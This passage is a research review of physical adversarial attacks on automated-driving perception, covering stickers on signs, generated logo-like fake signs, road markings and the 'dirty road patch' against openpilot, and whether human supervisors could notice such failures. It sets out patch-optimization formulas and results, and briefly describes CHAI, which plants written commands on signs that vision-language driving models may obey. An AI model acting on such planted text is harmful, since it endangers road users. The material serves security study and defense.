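# Physical attacks on vehicle perception, and whether human supervisors can catch them

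## How automated cars perceive the road, and who is meant to watch them

Cars that steer and brake by themselves depend on a perception system, the sensors and software that turn camera, LiDAR and radar signals into a list of objects, lanes and signs. A physical adversarial attack deliberately changes the world outside the car, or the light reaching its sensors, to put an error into that list. Stickers on a stop sign, a picture projected onto the road, or a laser aimed at a sensor can all do this. In a car with driver assistance, the driver is supposed to catch the error. A driverless taxi has no driver, though remote staff can sometimes help.

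The research is about ten years old. In *SoK* (security researchers' shorthand for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) date it from a 2017 paper that argued there was no need to worry about such attacks on cars' object detection. Two papers demonstrated working physical attacks in 2018. The 2022 review covers 53 papers on attacks and defenses. A newer review by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), also titled *SoK*, covers 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025.

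### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

An automated car may use up to three kinds of sensor to detect a stop sign. A camera is cheap and records a flat image with the detail needed to read the sign, but it works poorly in low light. LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of 3D points with precise distances. Radar uses radio waves to measure range, angle and speed. It works well in fog and rain, but its picture is coarse. Many cars combine the three, for instance by accepting an object when the box that the LiDAR software draws around it overlaps enough with the box from the camera software. This is of limited help with a stop sign, because LiDAR and radar detect little more than a plate on a pole, and the car relies on the camera to read the word on it.

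A neural network then searches each camera frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. This step, called detection, can miss even an unaltered sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed a printed stop sign at the side of a road, along the direction of travel from 45 meters away to 4, and ran the video through several common detectors. One detector, YOLO v3, found the unaltered sign in every frame at 15 to 20 meters but in only 80 percent of frames at 20 to 25 meters.

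Single frames are unreliable, so a tracking step follows detection. The tracker opens a record for an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and deletes the record only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, opens a record after four detections and deletes it after six misses. One research tracker deletes a record after 40 misses, which takes two seconds at 20 frames per second, compared with 0.3 seconds for Apollo.

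The planning software works from the list of tracked objects. If the list contains a stop sign, the software plans a stop at the line, and the control software applies the brakes. From 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 meters to stop. If the sign is not on the list by the time the car is that close, the car will cross the line even if the detector finds the sign a moment later.

These steps explain a result that surprised Wang and colleagues. They took the most effective published attacks on stop-sign detection, which made detectors miss the sign in about 45 percent of frames on average, and fed the measured miss rates into a driving simulator. The car stopped every time at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, because the misses came mostly at long range. Between 15 and 20 meters, the detector still recognized one altered sign in 90.4 percent of frames. If frames are independent, as the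 simulation assumed, the chance of missing the sign in any given six frames is below one in a million. The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that determine whether the car stops, and the share of runs in which it crossed the line rose from zero to about 70 percent on average. With other tracker and braking settings, one of the older attacks also caused violations in 18 percent of runs.

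An attack's reported "success rate" may be the share of frames in which a detector erred or the share of runs in which a car did something dangerous, and the two rates can differ widely. Shen and colleagues found that about three quarters of the papers they reviewed measured only detector errors.

Some cars do not divide the work this way. openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system from Comma.ai, uses one network to turn camera images into the information it needs to plan a path. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* that it has over 10,000 users and has driven more than 100 million miles. Much of the research below uses it because anyone can read its code. A perception error in openpilot still affects steering and speed, but an outsider has fewer intermediate steps to inspect.

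A network can miss a stop sign that any driver can read because it may not rely on the features people use, such as the eight sides or the four letters. A detector is a very long calculation that turns pixel values into scores, and training adjusts it only until it gives the right scores on a large set of labeled pictures. Someone who can work out how each pixel affects a score can search for a pattern whose small effects all change the score in the same direction, and print it as a patch. A person still sees a stop sign, with some odd marks on it. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, point out that drivers can identify a stop sign both before and after such a change.

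### What counts as a physical attack

Security researchers describe an attack by what the attacker can touch, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants.

A physical attacker can alter the surface of a sign or road, the shape or position of an object, and the light that reaches a camera or LiDAR, but not the car's software. Planting malware or tampering with a network's training data requires access to the inside of the system. Shen and colleagues class such attacks separately, and they made up only about 11 percent of the attacks in their review. In one borderline case, a group stuck a translucent film with colored spots onto the camera lens, which requires handling the car but leaves its software alone.

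Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the perception model. In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's full design, in a gray-box attack part of it, and in a black-box attack none. Two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed were white-box, and only 9 percent were black-box. White-box attacks are less theoretical than they may seem. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker could rent or buy the same car and reverse-engineer it, or download openpilot. Patterns computed against one perception model also sometimes work on another. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patterns designed with full knowledge of one model that also misled sign recognition in production cars from two leading brands.

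Most of these attacks have one of two goals. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real object or sign, while an appearing attack makes it perceive an object, lane or sign that is not there. LiDAR researchers call these "removal" and "injection". The production-car experiment was an appearing attack that used patterns resembling advertising logos or graffiti, which the software reads as traffic signs. An attack that makes the car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign does both. The earliest stop-sign work was of this mislabeling kind, according to *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), and hiding attacks developed from it.

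A hiding attack is harder for the person supervising the car to notice than an appearing attack, because the person has to realize that the car has failed to do something, such as brake. An appearing attack makes the car do something uncalled for, which the person can feel.

Perception systems also make errors without an attacker. Low sun can wash out a camera image, and rain can cover a lane line. An attacker, however, can choose where the error happens and make it last through the frames that matter, whereas an accidental error might flicker and leave the tracker unaffected. To the driver, the two can look identical. Both are often silent failures, in which the camera and software run normally but the list of objects is wrong. The system does not detect the error, so it gives no warning.

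### Who has the job of catching the error

The usual terms for the human's role come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, not to the whole car, so one car can offer several levels. Three of the levels are relevant here.

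At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise and openpilot. In a one-page chart, SAE (2021) tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features". The driver remains responsible for detecting and responding to objects and events, including any the system misses. The driver has the advantage of seeing the road directly, without relying on the car's sensors, but doesn't have a full view of the software's list of detected objects. The dashboard may show part of that list, but otherwise the driver has to infer from the car's movements whether it has registered a stop sign.

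At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under set conditions, such as in a motorway traffic jam. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over when the system asks. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. It expects the person to be "receptive", which demands less than supervision, and compares this to hearing a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. The person should also react to evident faults, such as a tire blowing out.

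This arrangement can miss attacks. If an attack hides a stop sign, the system does not detect that anything is missing, so it does not ask the human to take over. There is also no jolt or noise to alert them. The standard makes a Level 3 system responsible for monitoring its own performance, so no one else is assigned to spot a silent failure.

A Level 4 car needs no driver within its set conditions, and if something fails, it must bring itself to a safe stop. Waymo's cars are the familiar example, and Božović (2026) uses them as the reference point in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...*. A Level 4 car may also call on remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer a question or suggest a path while the car continues to drive itself. In remote driving, by contrast, a person at a distance steers and brakes directly. In one of SAE International's examples of remote assistance,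 a car halts before an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the car's cameras, recognizes an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The same process could help with an appearing attack, since a car that stops for something unreal may request help, but a car that has missed a real object has no reason to request it. The remote worker also sees the scene through the car's own cameras, without the independent view that a driver gets through the windshield.

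Automatic emergency braking (AEB) falls outside these levels because it intervenes only briefly, when a collision is imminent. It is not always an independent safeguard. Chen and colleagues note that in some models it relies on the same camera network that an attack has misled, while in others it has separate sensors, and that some cars switch it off when driver assistance is on. AEB also reacts only to something in the car's path, so it would not respond to a hidden stop sign.

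### Three conditions for a human correction

A person can correct an attack's effect only if they are watching, are able to notice the error, and have time to act.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a driver has to detect the altered sign, realize that the car's software might fail to recognize it, and foresee that the car may run through the junction. Psychologists call this combination of perceiving, understanding and anticipating situation awareness. A driver may see stickers on a stop sign without realizing that they could affect the car, since the sign is still plainly a stop sign and gives no obvious reason for alarm. Some attacks prevent drivers from detecting even the alteration. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) presents one that uses infrared light, which is invisible to people but can register on a camera. Attackers also have a motive to be discreet because, according to *The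 Outline of Deception* (2025), a sticker may have to stay up for a long time in full view of other road users.

At Level 2, the driver is responsible for watching the road but might not do it. SAE International states that its levels define expected roles, and that a driver who neglects the road still counts as the driver. People tend to monitor a system less when it usually works, a habit known as complacency, and attacks are rare enough that almost every trip will reinforce it.

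Chen and colleagues assume that a driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, a figure they take from transport guidelines and earlier studies. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels more than 33 meters in that time and then needs about 15 more to stop, so the driver would have to start reacting nearly 50 meters from the line. If the car had recognized the sign, it could have waited until about 26 meters from the line to brake gently, or 15 meters to brake hard. A supervising driver who trusts the car to stop, and waits to see whether it does, will therefore notice the failure too late to stop at the line.

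## Stickers and patches on road signs

A driver faces that late surprise at the stop line only if someone can make a real car miss or misread a real sign. Researchers have fooled sign-reading networks with stickers since 2017. Fooling cars that people can buy has proved much harder, and the results depend heavily on the car, the sign and the kind of attack.

### Computing a pattern that survives the road

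In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) set out to make a classifier label a stop sign as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. A classifier is a network that assigns a label to a picture, in this case of a single sign. They had a full copy of the network, so their software could adjust the pixels step by step to raise the score for "Speed Limit 45".

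On a computer, changes too faint for a person to see are often enough. On a street, a camera might not register them. The attacker also can't repaint whatever stands behind the sign, a printer can't reproduce every color, and an approaching car sees the sign from a new distance and angle in each frame. The group wrote these difficulties into the quantity that its software minimized:

$$\underset{\delta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\; \lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^{\ast}\big)$$

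The pattern $\delta$ is a change in color for every pixel, and "argmin" means the $\delta$ that makes the whole expression as small as possible.

The last term steers the search toward patterns that fool the classifier. Each $x_i$ is a picture of the sign, drawn from a collection $X^V$ that covers many viewing conditions. Some are photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are copies that software has cropped, brightened or warped. $T_i$ fits the pattern to each picture, so the pattern tilts when the sign does. The classifier is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its internal numbers, which are set by training, and $y^{\ast}$ is the label the attacker wants. The loss $J$ measures how far the classifier's output is from that label, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over all the pictures. A pattern that works only from straight ahead gets a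 poor average, so the search moves toward patterns that work from many positions.

The mask, $M_x$, is a grid the size of the picture, with ones where the pattern may appear and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the pattern by the mask confines it to part of the sign. The group first let the pattern spread over the whole sign to find the regions where the classifier was most sensitive, then restricted it to shapes in those regions. They made the shapes look like graffiti, which most people see on signs and ignore.

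The other two terms keep the change small and the pattern printable. $\lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p$ is the overall size of the change, where $p$ selects one of several standard measures, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the size penalty. NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies together each pattern color's distances from all the colors a printer can produce, then sums these products across the pattern. A color the printer can match exactly contributes zero.

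To test the stickers, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from a stop sign, and drove toward it at up to 20 miles per hour. They ran the classifier on every tenth frame. It labeled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8 percent of the frames tested, and it labeled an unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame tested.

The researchers tested a classifier they had trained themselves, not a self-driving car, although the result drew headlines about confusing self-driving cars. They cropped the sign out of each frame of the phone video by hand before running the classifier, whereas a car has to detect the sign first. Within months, another group replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), but by December 2017 Eykholt and colleagues had extended their method to a detector.

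The classifier was also an unusually easy target. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) compared three networks that researchers often attack, including this one, with five general-purpose image networks. On digital images, the classifier from the 2017 drive-by test was the easiest of the eight to fool, while two of the general-purpose networks resisted both kinds of pattern tested. The researchers then printed altered stop signs for the first three networks, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera toward them. The 2017 design, trained as usual on about 7,000 images of American signs, gave the attacker's label in every frame. When trained on a German collection of about 52,000 images, it gave that label in 2 percent of frames for a faint pattern and 39 percent for a conspicuous one. The researchers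 suspect that the size of the collection explains the difference. If so, many published success rates are a poor guide to attacks on a production car, whose network has presumably learned from far more signs than either collection contains.

### A strip of tape and two Teslas

In 2020 the security company McAfee published a test on real cars. Its researchers had computed stickers to fool their own classifier, which took images of signs from a webcam. They then showed a stickered 35-mile-per-hour sign to two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which read signs with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The display in the car showed a limit of 85. The researchers removed stickers to find when the attack would fail, but the car still read 85 when the only alteration was a single strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

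On these cars, the driver could set the cruise control to the detected speed limit by tapping a lever twice. When the researcher at the wheel did this, the car began to accelerate toward 85 mph, and he braked well before it reached that speed. According to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists. But the researcher expected the car to speed up, so his quick reaction is weak evidence of how quickly other drivers would react.

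The finding applied to one generation of equipment. McAfee also did what it called very limited testing on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera, which read the sign correctly. By then, new Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read speed limit signs at all. The test is still unusual because the altered sign changed a production car's speed, whereas later tests on production cars have mostly checked which sign appears on the dashboard.

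The tape may not belong in the same category as a computed pattern. A 3 with a long middle bar looks a little more like an 8 to anyone, whereas Eykholt's stickers exploit quirks of a particular network. The difference matters because an ambiguous digit can mislead many makes of car.

For *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars*, Babić, Babić and colleagues (2021) drove 17 cars from 14 brands, most of them built in 2020, past speed limit and no-overtaking signs on a campus road in Zagreb. Each car passed each version of the signs once. With new, unaltered signs in sunny weather, the cars displayed the right sign 73 percent of the time, nothing 22 percent and a wrong sign 5 percent. Many of the signs for which the cars displayed nothing were no-overtaking signs, which some models don't read. The wrong readings were all of speed limits and came from four cars, one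 of which read a 90 as a 30.

The researchers then stuck small pieces of black paper on the signs, for instance to make a 60 resemble an 80. In one set of altered signs, wrong readings rose from 5 percent to 27 percent. Nine of the 17 cars misread the altered 60, and 13 misread the altered 90. In a second set, wrong readings came to 14 percent, and the cars failed to recognize most of the other signs. With graffiti over the symbols, the cars produced almost no readings.

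No one computed any of these changes. They provide a baseline for judging more sophisticated attacks, since a car that displays the wrong limit after passing a patched sign might have displayed it without the patch. A supervising driver whose car shows a wrong or missing speed limit every few days also has little reason to treat the next error as suspicious.

### Computed patches on four production cars

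Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars of several brands from the 2023 and 2024 model years and found that computed patches did much worse than black paper. Ningfei Wang also led the 2023 simulation study of stop-sign attacks described above. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the group does not identify the four cars, but says they were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023.

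One of the cars read only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one read both, which gave the group five functions to attack. Because carmakers keep their networks secret, the group chose three published hiding attacks, including Eykholt's, that had each already worked on networks other than the one it was designed for. The group computed each attack against two public detectors, which gave six patterns to try on each function. None of the original teams had released their code, so the group rebuilt the attacks. The rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better on the original networks.

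The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car approached the sign from about 50 meters away at 5 miles per hour, three times for each pattern. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

| Car and sign | Patterns that hid the sign, out of six | Car remembers a sign that has disappeared |
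|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 | Yes |

Both successful patterns worked on all three passes. An outsider who knew nothing about Car 2's software could therefore reliably stop it from displaying a stop sign. One of the two patterns used Eykholt's method, which had fooled unfamiliar networks only 19 percent of the time in earlier tests. The other 28 combinations of pattern and function failed on every pass. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, while the original papers had reported an average of 52 percent on unfamiliar networks. The attack with the best record had worked 90 percent of the time on unfamiliar networks and had fooled an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

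Even on Car 2, Eykholt's method worked on the stop-sign function only when the group computed the pattern against one of the two public detectors. None of the patterns hid a speed limit sign from that car. An attacker would have to test several patterns on the target's model of car beforehand, and the attack would then work only on that model.

With only three passes, a pattern that works one time in ten would probably have looked like a complete failure. The low speed may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes over 20 seconds to cover 50 meters, while at 30 it takes less than 4. The slower car has many more chances to detect the sign, and Wang and colleagues found that one brief detection is enough in most of these cars.

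### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the group parked each car, held up a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, and removed the sign. They waited up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. The speed limit appeared on the dashboard just as the car passed the empty spot, and the stop sign stayed on display until the car had gone by. The group calls this spatial memorization, meaning that the car stores a sign's type and position until it has passed that position, however long that takes. The ordinary trackers described earlier drop an object within about three seconds after it disappears from view.

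If a vehicle remembers a sign after one second of clear detection, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack has to work for only that second. Briefly projecting a fake sign could work the same way.

Wang and colleagues express this as a formula, simplified here. Suppose the car covers $m$ stretches of road on its way to the sign, each just long enough for it to detect and store a sign, and a pattern works on any one stretch with probability $x$. A hiding attack must work on every stretch, so it succeeds with probability $x^m$. An appearing attack must work on at least one, so it succeeds with probability $1-(1-x)^m$. With $x$ at 50 percent and five stretches, hiding succeeds about 3 percent of the time and appearing about 97 percent. The number of stretches is $m = d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, $v$ is its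 speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store a sign. A faster car covers fewer stretches, which makes hiding easier.

The usual measure of success, the share of frames in which a pattern works, does not show this. A pattern that never works in the far half of the approach but always works in the near half scores 50 percent, whether the attacker wants to hide a sign or create one. But on a car with this kind of memory, the hiding attack would always fail and the appearing attack would always succeed.

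The group rescored the published attacks this way, using printed signs that it filmed outdoors and common speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour. Against the network it was designed for, Eykholt's method hid a stop sign in 57 percent of frames. It worked in every frame beyond 25 meters but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 meters, so a car would almost always have stored the sign before reaching it. By the formula, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6 percent. Between the same two measures, the rates for the other two attacks fell from 87 to 45 percent and from 48 to 5 percent. On networks the attacks were not designed for, the average for all three fell from 39 to 13 percent.

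Accounting for memory sometimes reversed the ranking of attacks. One earlier paper presented both a hiding and an appearing attack. On the network they were designed for, the hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames, but once memory was taken into account, the appearing attack had the higher success rate, 88 percent to 45. Frame counts can also overstate the value of a refinement. A technique for extending the range of an appearing attack raised the share of frames in which it worked from under 70 percent to over 80, but by the measure that accounts for memory, the attack already succeeded 98 percent of the time without it.

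These are calculations based on academic networks, because the group tested only hiding attacks on the cars. The formula treats the stretches of road as independent. If the same glare helps a pattern along the whole approach, hiding will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Memory also can't explain everything in the table. All six patterns failed on Car 1, which has no such memory, and the only car that any pattern fooled was Car 2, which does. Much of the failure is probably due to differences between the cars' networks and the public ones.

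In the 2023 simulations, the redesigned attacks caused violations by hiding the stop sign at the distances where the car has to start braking. A car that had stored the sign in memory from farther away would still have stopped. This mostly helps the supervising driver, because a missed sign is harder to notice than a falsely detected one. Some false detections are also hard to notice, since a false speed limit might make the car go only 10 miles per hour faster.

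### Signs drawn by an image generator

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* introduced DiffSign, the method that produced the logo-like patterns mentioned earlier, which made production cars display false signs. Older methods adjust pixels one by one and tend to produce colorful noise. DiffSign instead adjusts the inputs to an image generator, a model that refines random noise into a picture matching a written description. The result therefore still looks like a drawing of something, such as a ghost painted on a red shape.

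The software optimizes the picture both to make a sign detector more confident that it is, for example, a stop sign, and to match a description from which the researchers have removed the sign's own features, such as the word "STOP". Without the second goal, the generator tends to write the word on the picture, producing a fake sign that anyone can read. As in Eykholt's method, the software also varies the viewing conditions and the background during the search.

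DiffSign's patterns worked on other networks far better than older patterns did. In digital tests, eight detectors picked up its false stop sign 83 percent of the time on average. An older pixel-based pattern scored 99 percent on the detector it was designed for but averaged 17 percent across all eight. According to the DiffSign paper, the reasons are poorly understood. Part of the explanation may be that detectors seem to rely more on a stop sign's shape and color than on its lettering. Pictures without the word still fooled the detector 82 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for pictures without the usual shape. People rely on the word, and most participants in the paper's survey did not take the patterns for real signs.

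For the road test, the researchers printed posters 60 centimeters across and placed them either straight ahead or off to one side. They drove two production cars past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. The displays showed the false signs, a 5-kilometer-per-hour speed limit and a "Children Crossing" warning, on 97 percent of the passes. The researchers moved the car away between passes to clear its memory, a precaution they took from Wang's study.

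The gap between this 97 percent and the 6.7 percent for hiding attacks doesn't measure how much attacks have improved, because the cars and signs were different and an appearing attack has to succeed only once. The result fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier than hiding attacks on cars that remember signs, although two cars are a small sample.

Neither car braked for a false sign in these tests, and one did not read stop signs at all. The reported emergency stops took place in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs but never for the older patterns. The researchers attribute this to the older patterns' shorter range. In outdoor video, the older pixel-based pattern worked only from about 15 meters, while DiffSign's worked from 30. The stop-sign pattern worked in 85 percent of frames on sunny days but 48 percent at night.

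### Patterns on clothing and written commands

A pattern that makes a car detect a nonexistent sign can go on anything that faces the road, including a person. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts in a driving simulator. A shirt is much smaller than a stop sign, and a single pedestrian never made the car stop in ten runs. The researchers then split the picture between two pedestrians so that the halves lined up from the car's camera. The car never stopped when the pair stood still, but it stopped in five out of ten runs when they walked along the sidewalk at the car's speed, which kept the picture in view for longer.

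The computed pattern may have contributed little to the five stops. Two walking pedestrians with the plain flower on their shirts stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and two in ordinary shirts stopped it once. With so few runs, the difference between five stops and three could easily be chance. The driving software also reported stop signs more often, relative to pedestrians, for the plain flower than for the one with the computed pattern. The researchers had removed a real stop sign from the intersection, and the software tended to report stop signs there even with no pedestrians in sight. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a large red shape that stays in view can pass for a stop sign than that the shape needs a specially computed pattern. No one has shown the attack on a real vehicle.

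The driving software in that simulation, Simlingo, uses a vision-language model, a type of language model that can interpret camera images and read text in them. A conventional sign reader can only pick a label from a fixed list, but a vision-language model may treat a sentence on a sign as an instruction. Luis Burbano and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack they named CHAI, for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Their software searches for wordings that change the model's decision, and the attacker then displays the words on a sign in the scene. A person can read such a sign, but to recognize the attack they would need to know that the car might obey it. The group tested CHAI on driving and drone models and on a small robotic vehicle, but not on a production car.

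## False lane markings and patches on the car ahead

A misread sign may change only a number on the dashboard. Mistakes about lane lines or the distance to the car ahead affect driving more directly, because a Level 2 system uses both many times a second to set its steering and speed.

### From camera image to steering wheel

Automated lane centering keeps a car in the middle of its lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as three steps. First, the software crops each camera frame to the road ahead, and a neural network finds points along the left and right lane lines. The software then fits a curve through each set of points. Second, it plans a path midway between the two curves and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. Third, the car turns the steering wheel toward that angle, but only by a limited amount at a time. On the cars in the study,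 openpilot's limit was 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second.

This limit makes a brief error almost harmless. A new camera frame arrives every twentieth of a second, so even if a fooled network makes the software command a 90-degree turn, the steering wheel moves only 1.25 degrees before the next frame. At 45 miles per hour, that shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters. A car must shift about 74 centimeters to leave its lane on a highway, and about 29 on a narrower local road.

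If the error recurs in every frame, however, the shift grows quickly. The turned wheels keep changing the direction in which the car points, and the more the car points away from the lane, the faster it moves sideways. If the front wheels turn at a steady rate $r$, the sideways shift $y$ after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$y \approx \frac{v^2 r}{6L}\,t^3$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $L$ is the distance between its axles. Because the time is cubed, an error that lasts twice as long moves the car eight times as far. For a typical family car at 45 miles per hour, with the steering wheel turning as fast as openpilot's limit allows, the formula gives about 9 centimeters after half a second and about 70 after a full second. Twenty bad frames in a row can therefore bring a car to the edge of a highway lane.

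An attack on lane centering has to keep working while the car moves and the view changes. If the car drifts after one bad frame, the next good frame shows it off-center and the system steers back. Accidental errors seldom last long enough to prevent this correction.

### Tencent's stickers

Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, tested such an attack on a Tesla Model S. For *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the researchers reverse-engineered the car's software so they could feed altered images to the lane detector and read its output.

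Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to make the detector miss a lane line. Heavy digital noise on the line worked, but milder noise had almost no effect. On a real road, patches placed around a line removed it from the car's display. The lab concluded that even the smallest change that worked was so conspicuous that it would be hard not to alert the driver.

Making a false lane appear was much easier. *Too Good to Be Safe*, a 2021 follow-up by Jing, Tang and colleagues, some of them from the lab, explains that the detector was so sensitive that it accepted small marks on the road as a lane. The team's software searched for markings that were as faint as possible but produced as clear a false lane as possible. It repeatedly added a marking to the camera image, checked the detected lane and adjusted the marking, without using any information about how the network worked. Jing and colleagues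 report that one of the resulting markings would be only a centimeter wide on the road.

The researchers put stickers on the road at an intersection. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* reports that they used three. The car, which was steering itself, followed the false lane into the lane for oncoming traffic. SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot Hack Raises New Self-Driving Car Concerns* quotes the lab's explanation that the car based this decision only on the lane lines its camera detected. The software could have ignored the false line if it had also checked where the line led.

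Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, since "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time". The controls do allow this, but the driver must first notice the error and have time to react.

Tencent's stickers worked at a spot with no real lane lines. Sato and colleagues tested the same approach on marked roads by drawing false white lines on recorded footage and running openpilot on it. They tried every position on a fine grid and kept the most effective one for each scene. False lines 12 meters long, more than twice the length of the stickers, pulled the car out of its lane in only 2.5 percent of cases.

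### The dirty road patch

Sato and colleagues instead computed a pattern that covers a large area of the lane and looks like dirt on a repaired stretch of road. The pattern is gray and darker than the lane lines. Where it would cover a real line, the researchers redrew the line on top, so a driver sees the same lane with a stained surface.

The car's own movement makes such a pattern hard to compute. If the patch turns the car to the left, the camera sees the rest of the patch from farther left, so the later images depend on how far the pattern has already moved the car. The researchers therefore simulated the drive as they searched for a pattern. Their software starts with a recording of an ordinary trip along the road. It adds the current pattern to a frame, runs openpilot's lane detection and steering on the result, and uses a simple model of the car's motion to predict where the car will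 be at the next frame. It then shifts and rotates the next recorded frame to show the view from that position. At the end of the recording, the software adjusts the pattern and begins again.

To know how to adjust the pattern, the software has to calculate how each pixel affects the outcome. The steering calculation doesn't allow this, so the researchers targeted the planned path instead. To push a car to the left, the software looks for a pattern that makes this sum as large as possible:

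$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{d}\rho_t'(d)$$

Here $\rho_t(d)$ is the sideways position of the planned path at distance $d$ ahead of the car in frame $t$, and $\rho_t'(d)$ is the path's slope at that point. A large sum means the path bends left in frame after frame, and the steering follows it. A separate penalty keeps the pattern faint.

The researchers tested the method on 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads, with one attack to the left and one to the right on each clip. The simulated car left its lane in 97.5 to 100 percent of the 80 cases, depending on how faint the pattern was, and took 0.9 seconds on average to do so. That average time is close to what the cubic formula gives for a car whose steering wheel turns as fast as it can.

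They also compared the patch with two simpler attacks covering the same area. One was the drawn white line. The other was a pattern computed, like Eykholt's stickers, to work despite random changes of viewpoint, but without simulating how the car would move in response.

| Share of cases in which the car left its lane | 12 m long | 18 m long | 24 m long | 36 m long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty road patch | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
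| Pattern that ignores the car's response | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| Drawn white line | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

Simulating the car's response clearly helps the attack, especially when the patch is short. The attack's main practical weakness is the size of the patch. The table shows that a reliable one is as wide as the lane and longer than two buses, and someone has to lay it on a public road without being stopped.

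In these tests, the patch existed only as pixels added to recorded footage. To test a printed version, the researchers built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed a real openpilot camera at it. With the printed patch in place, openpilot output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees the pattern was designed to produce. Without the patch, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right. The result held in 12 lighting conditions, from sunset to an overcast midday. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reported sideways shifts of 0.8 to 1.2 meters at 45 miles per hour in another simulation, also enough for a car to leave a highway lane.

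The researchers also tested a real car, a 2019 Toyota Camry running openpilot. Instead of putting a patch on the road, they inserted the lane errors that the patch had caused in the simulator into openpilot's software as the car drove at 28 miles per hour toward cardboard boxes just outside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the errors and in none of the ten without. The lane departure warning did not go off because it relied on the same false lane lines as the steering, and the Camry's automatic emergency braking never activated.

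Sato and colleagues tested each step from printed pattern to collision, but never all the steps together on a full-size road. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for such end-to-end tests on real hardware. The results from Sato's team also apply only to openpilot, mainly a version from December 2019. Patches computed for one of three differently built openpilot networks worked on the others 63 percent of the time on average, and the team could not test Tesla's or General Motors' systems.

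### Lane lines made of sunlight

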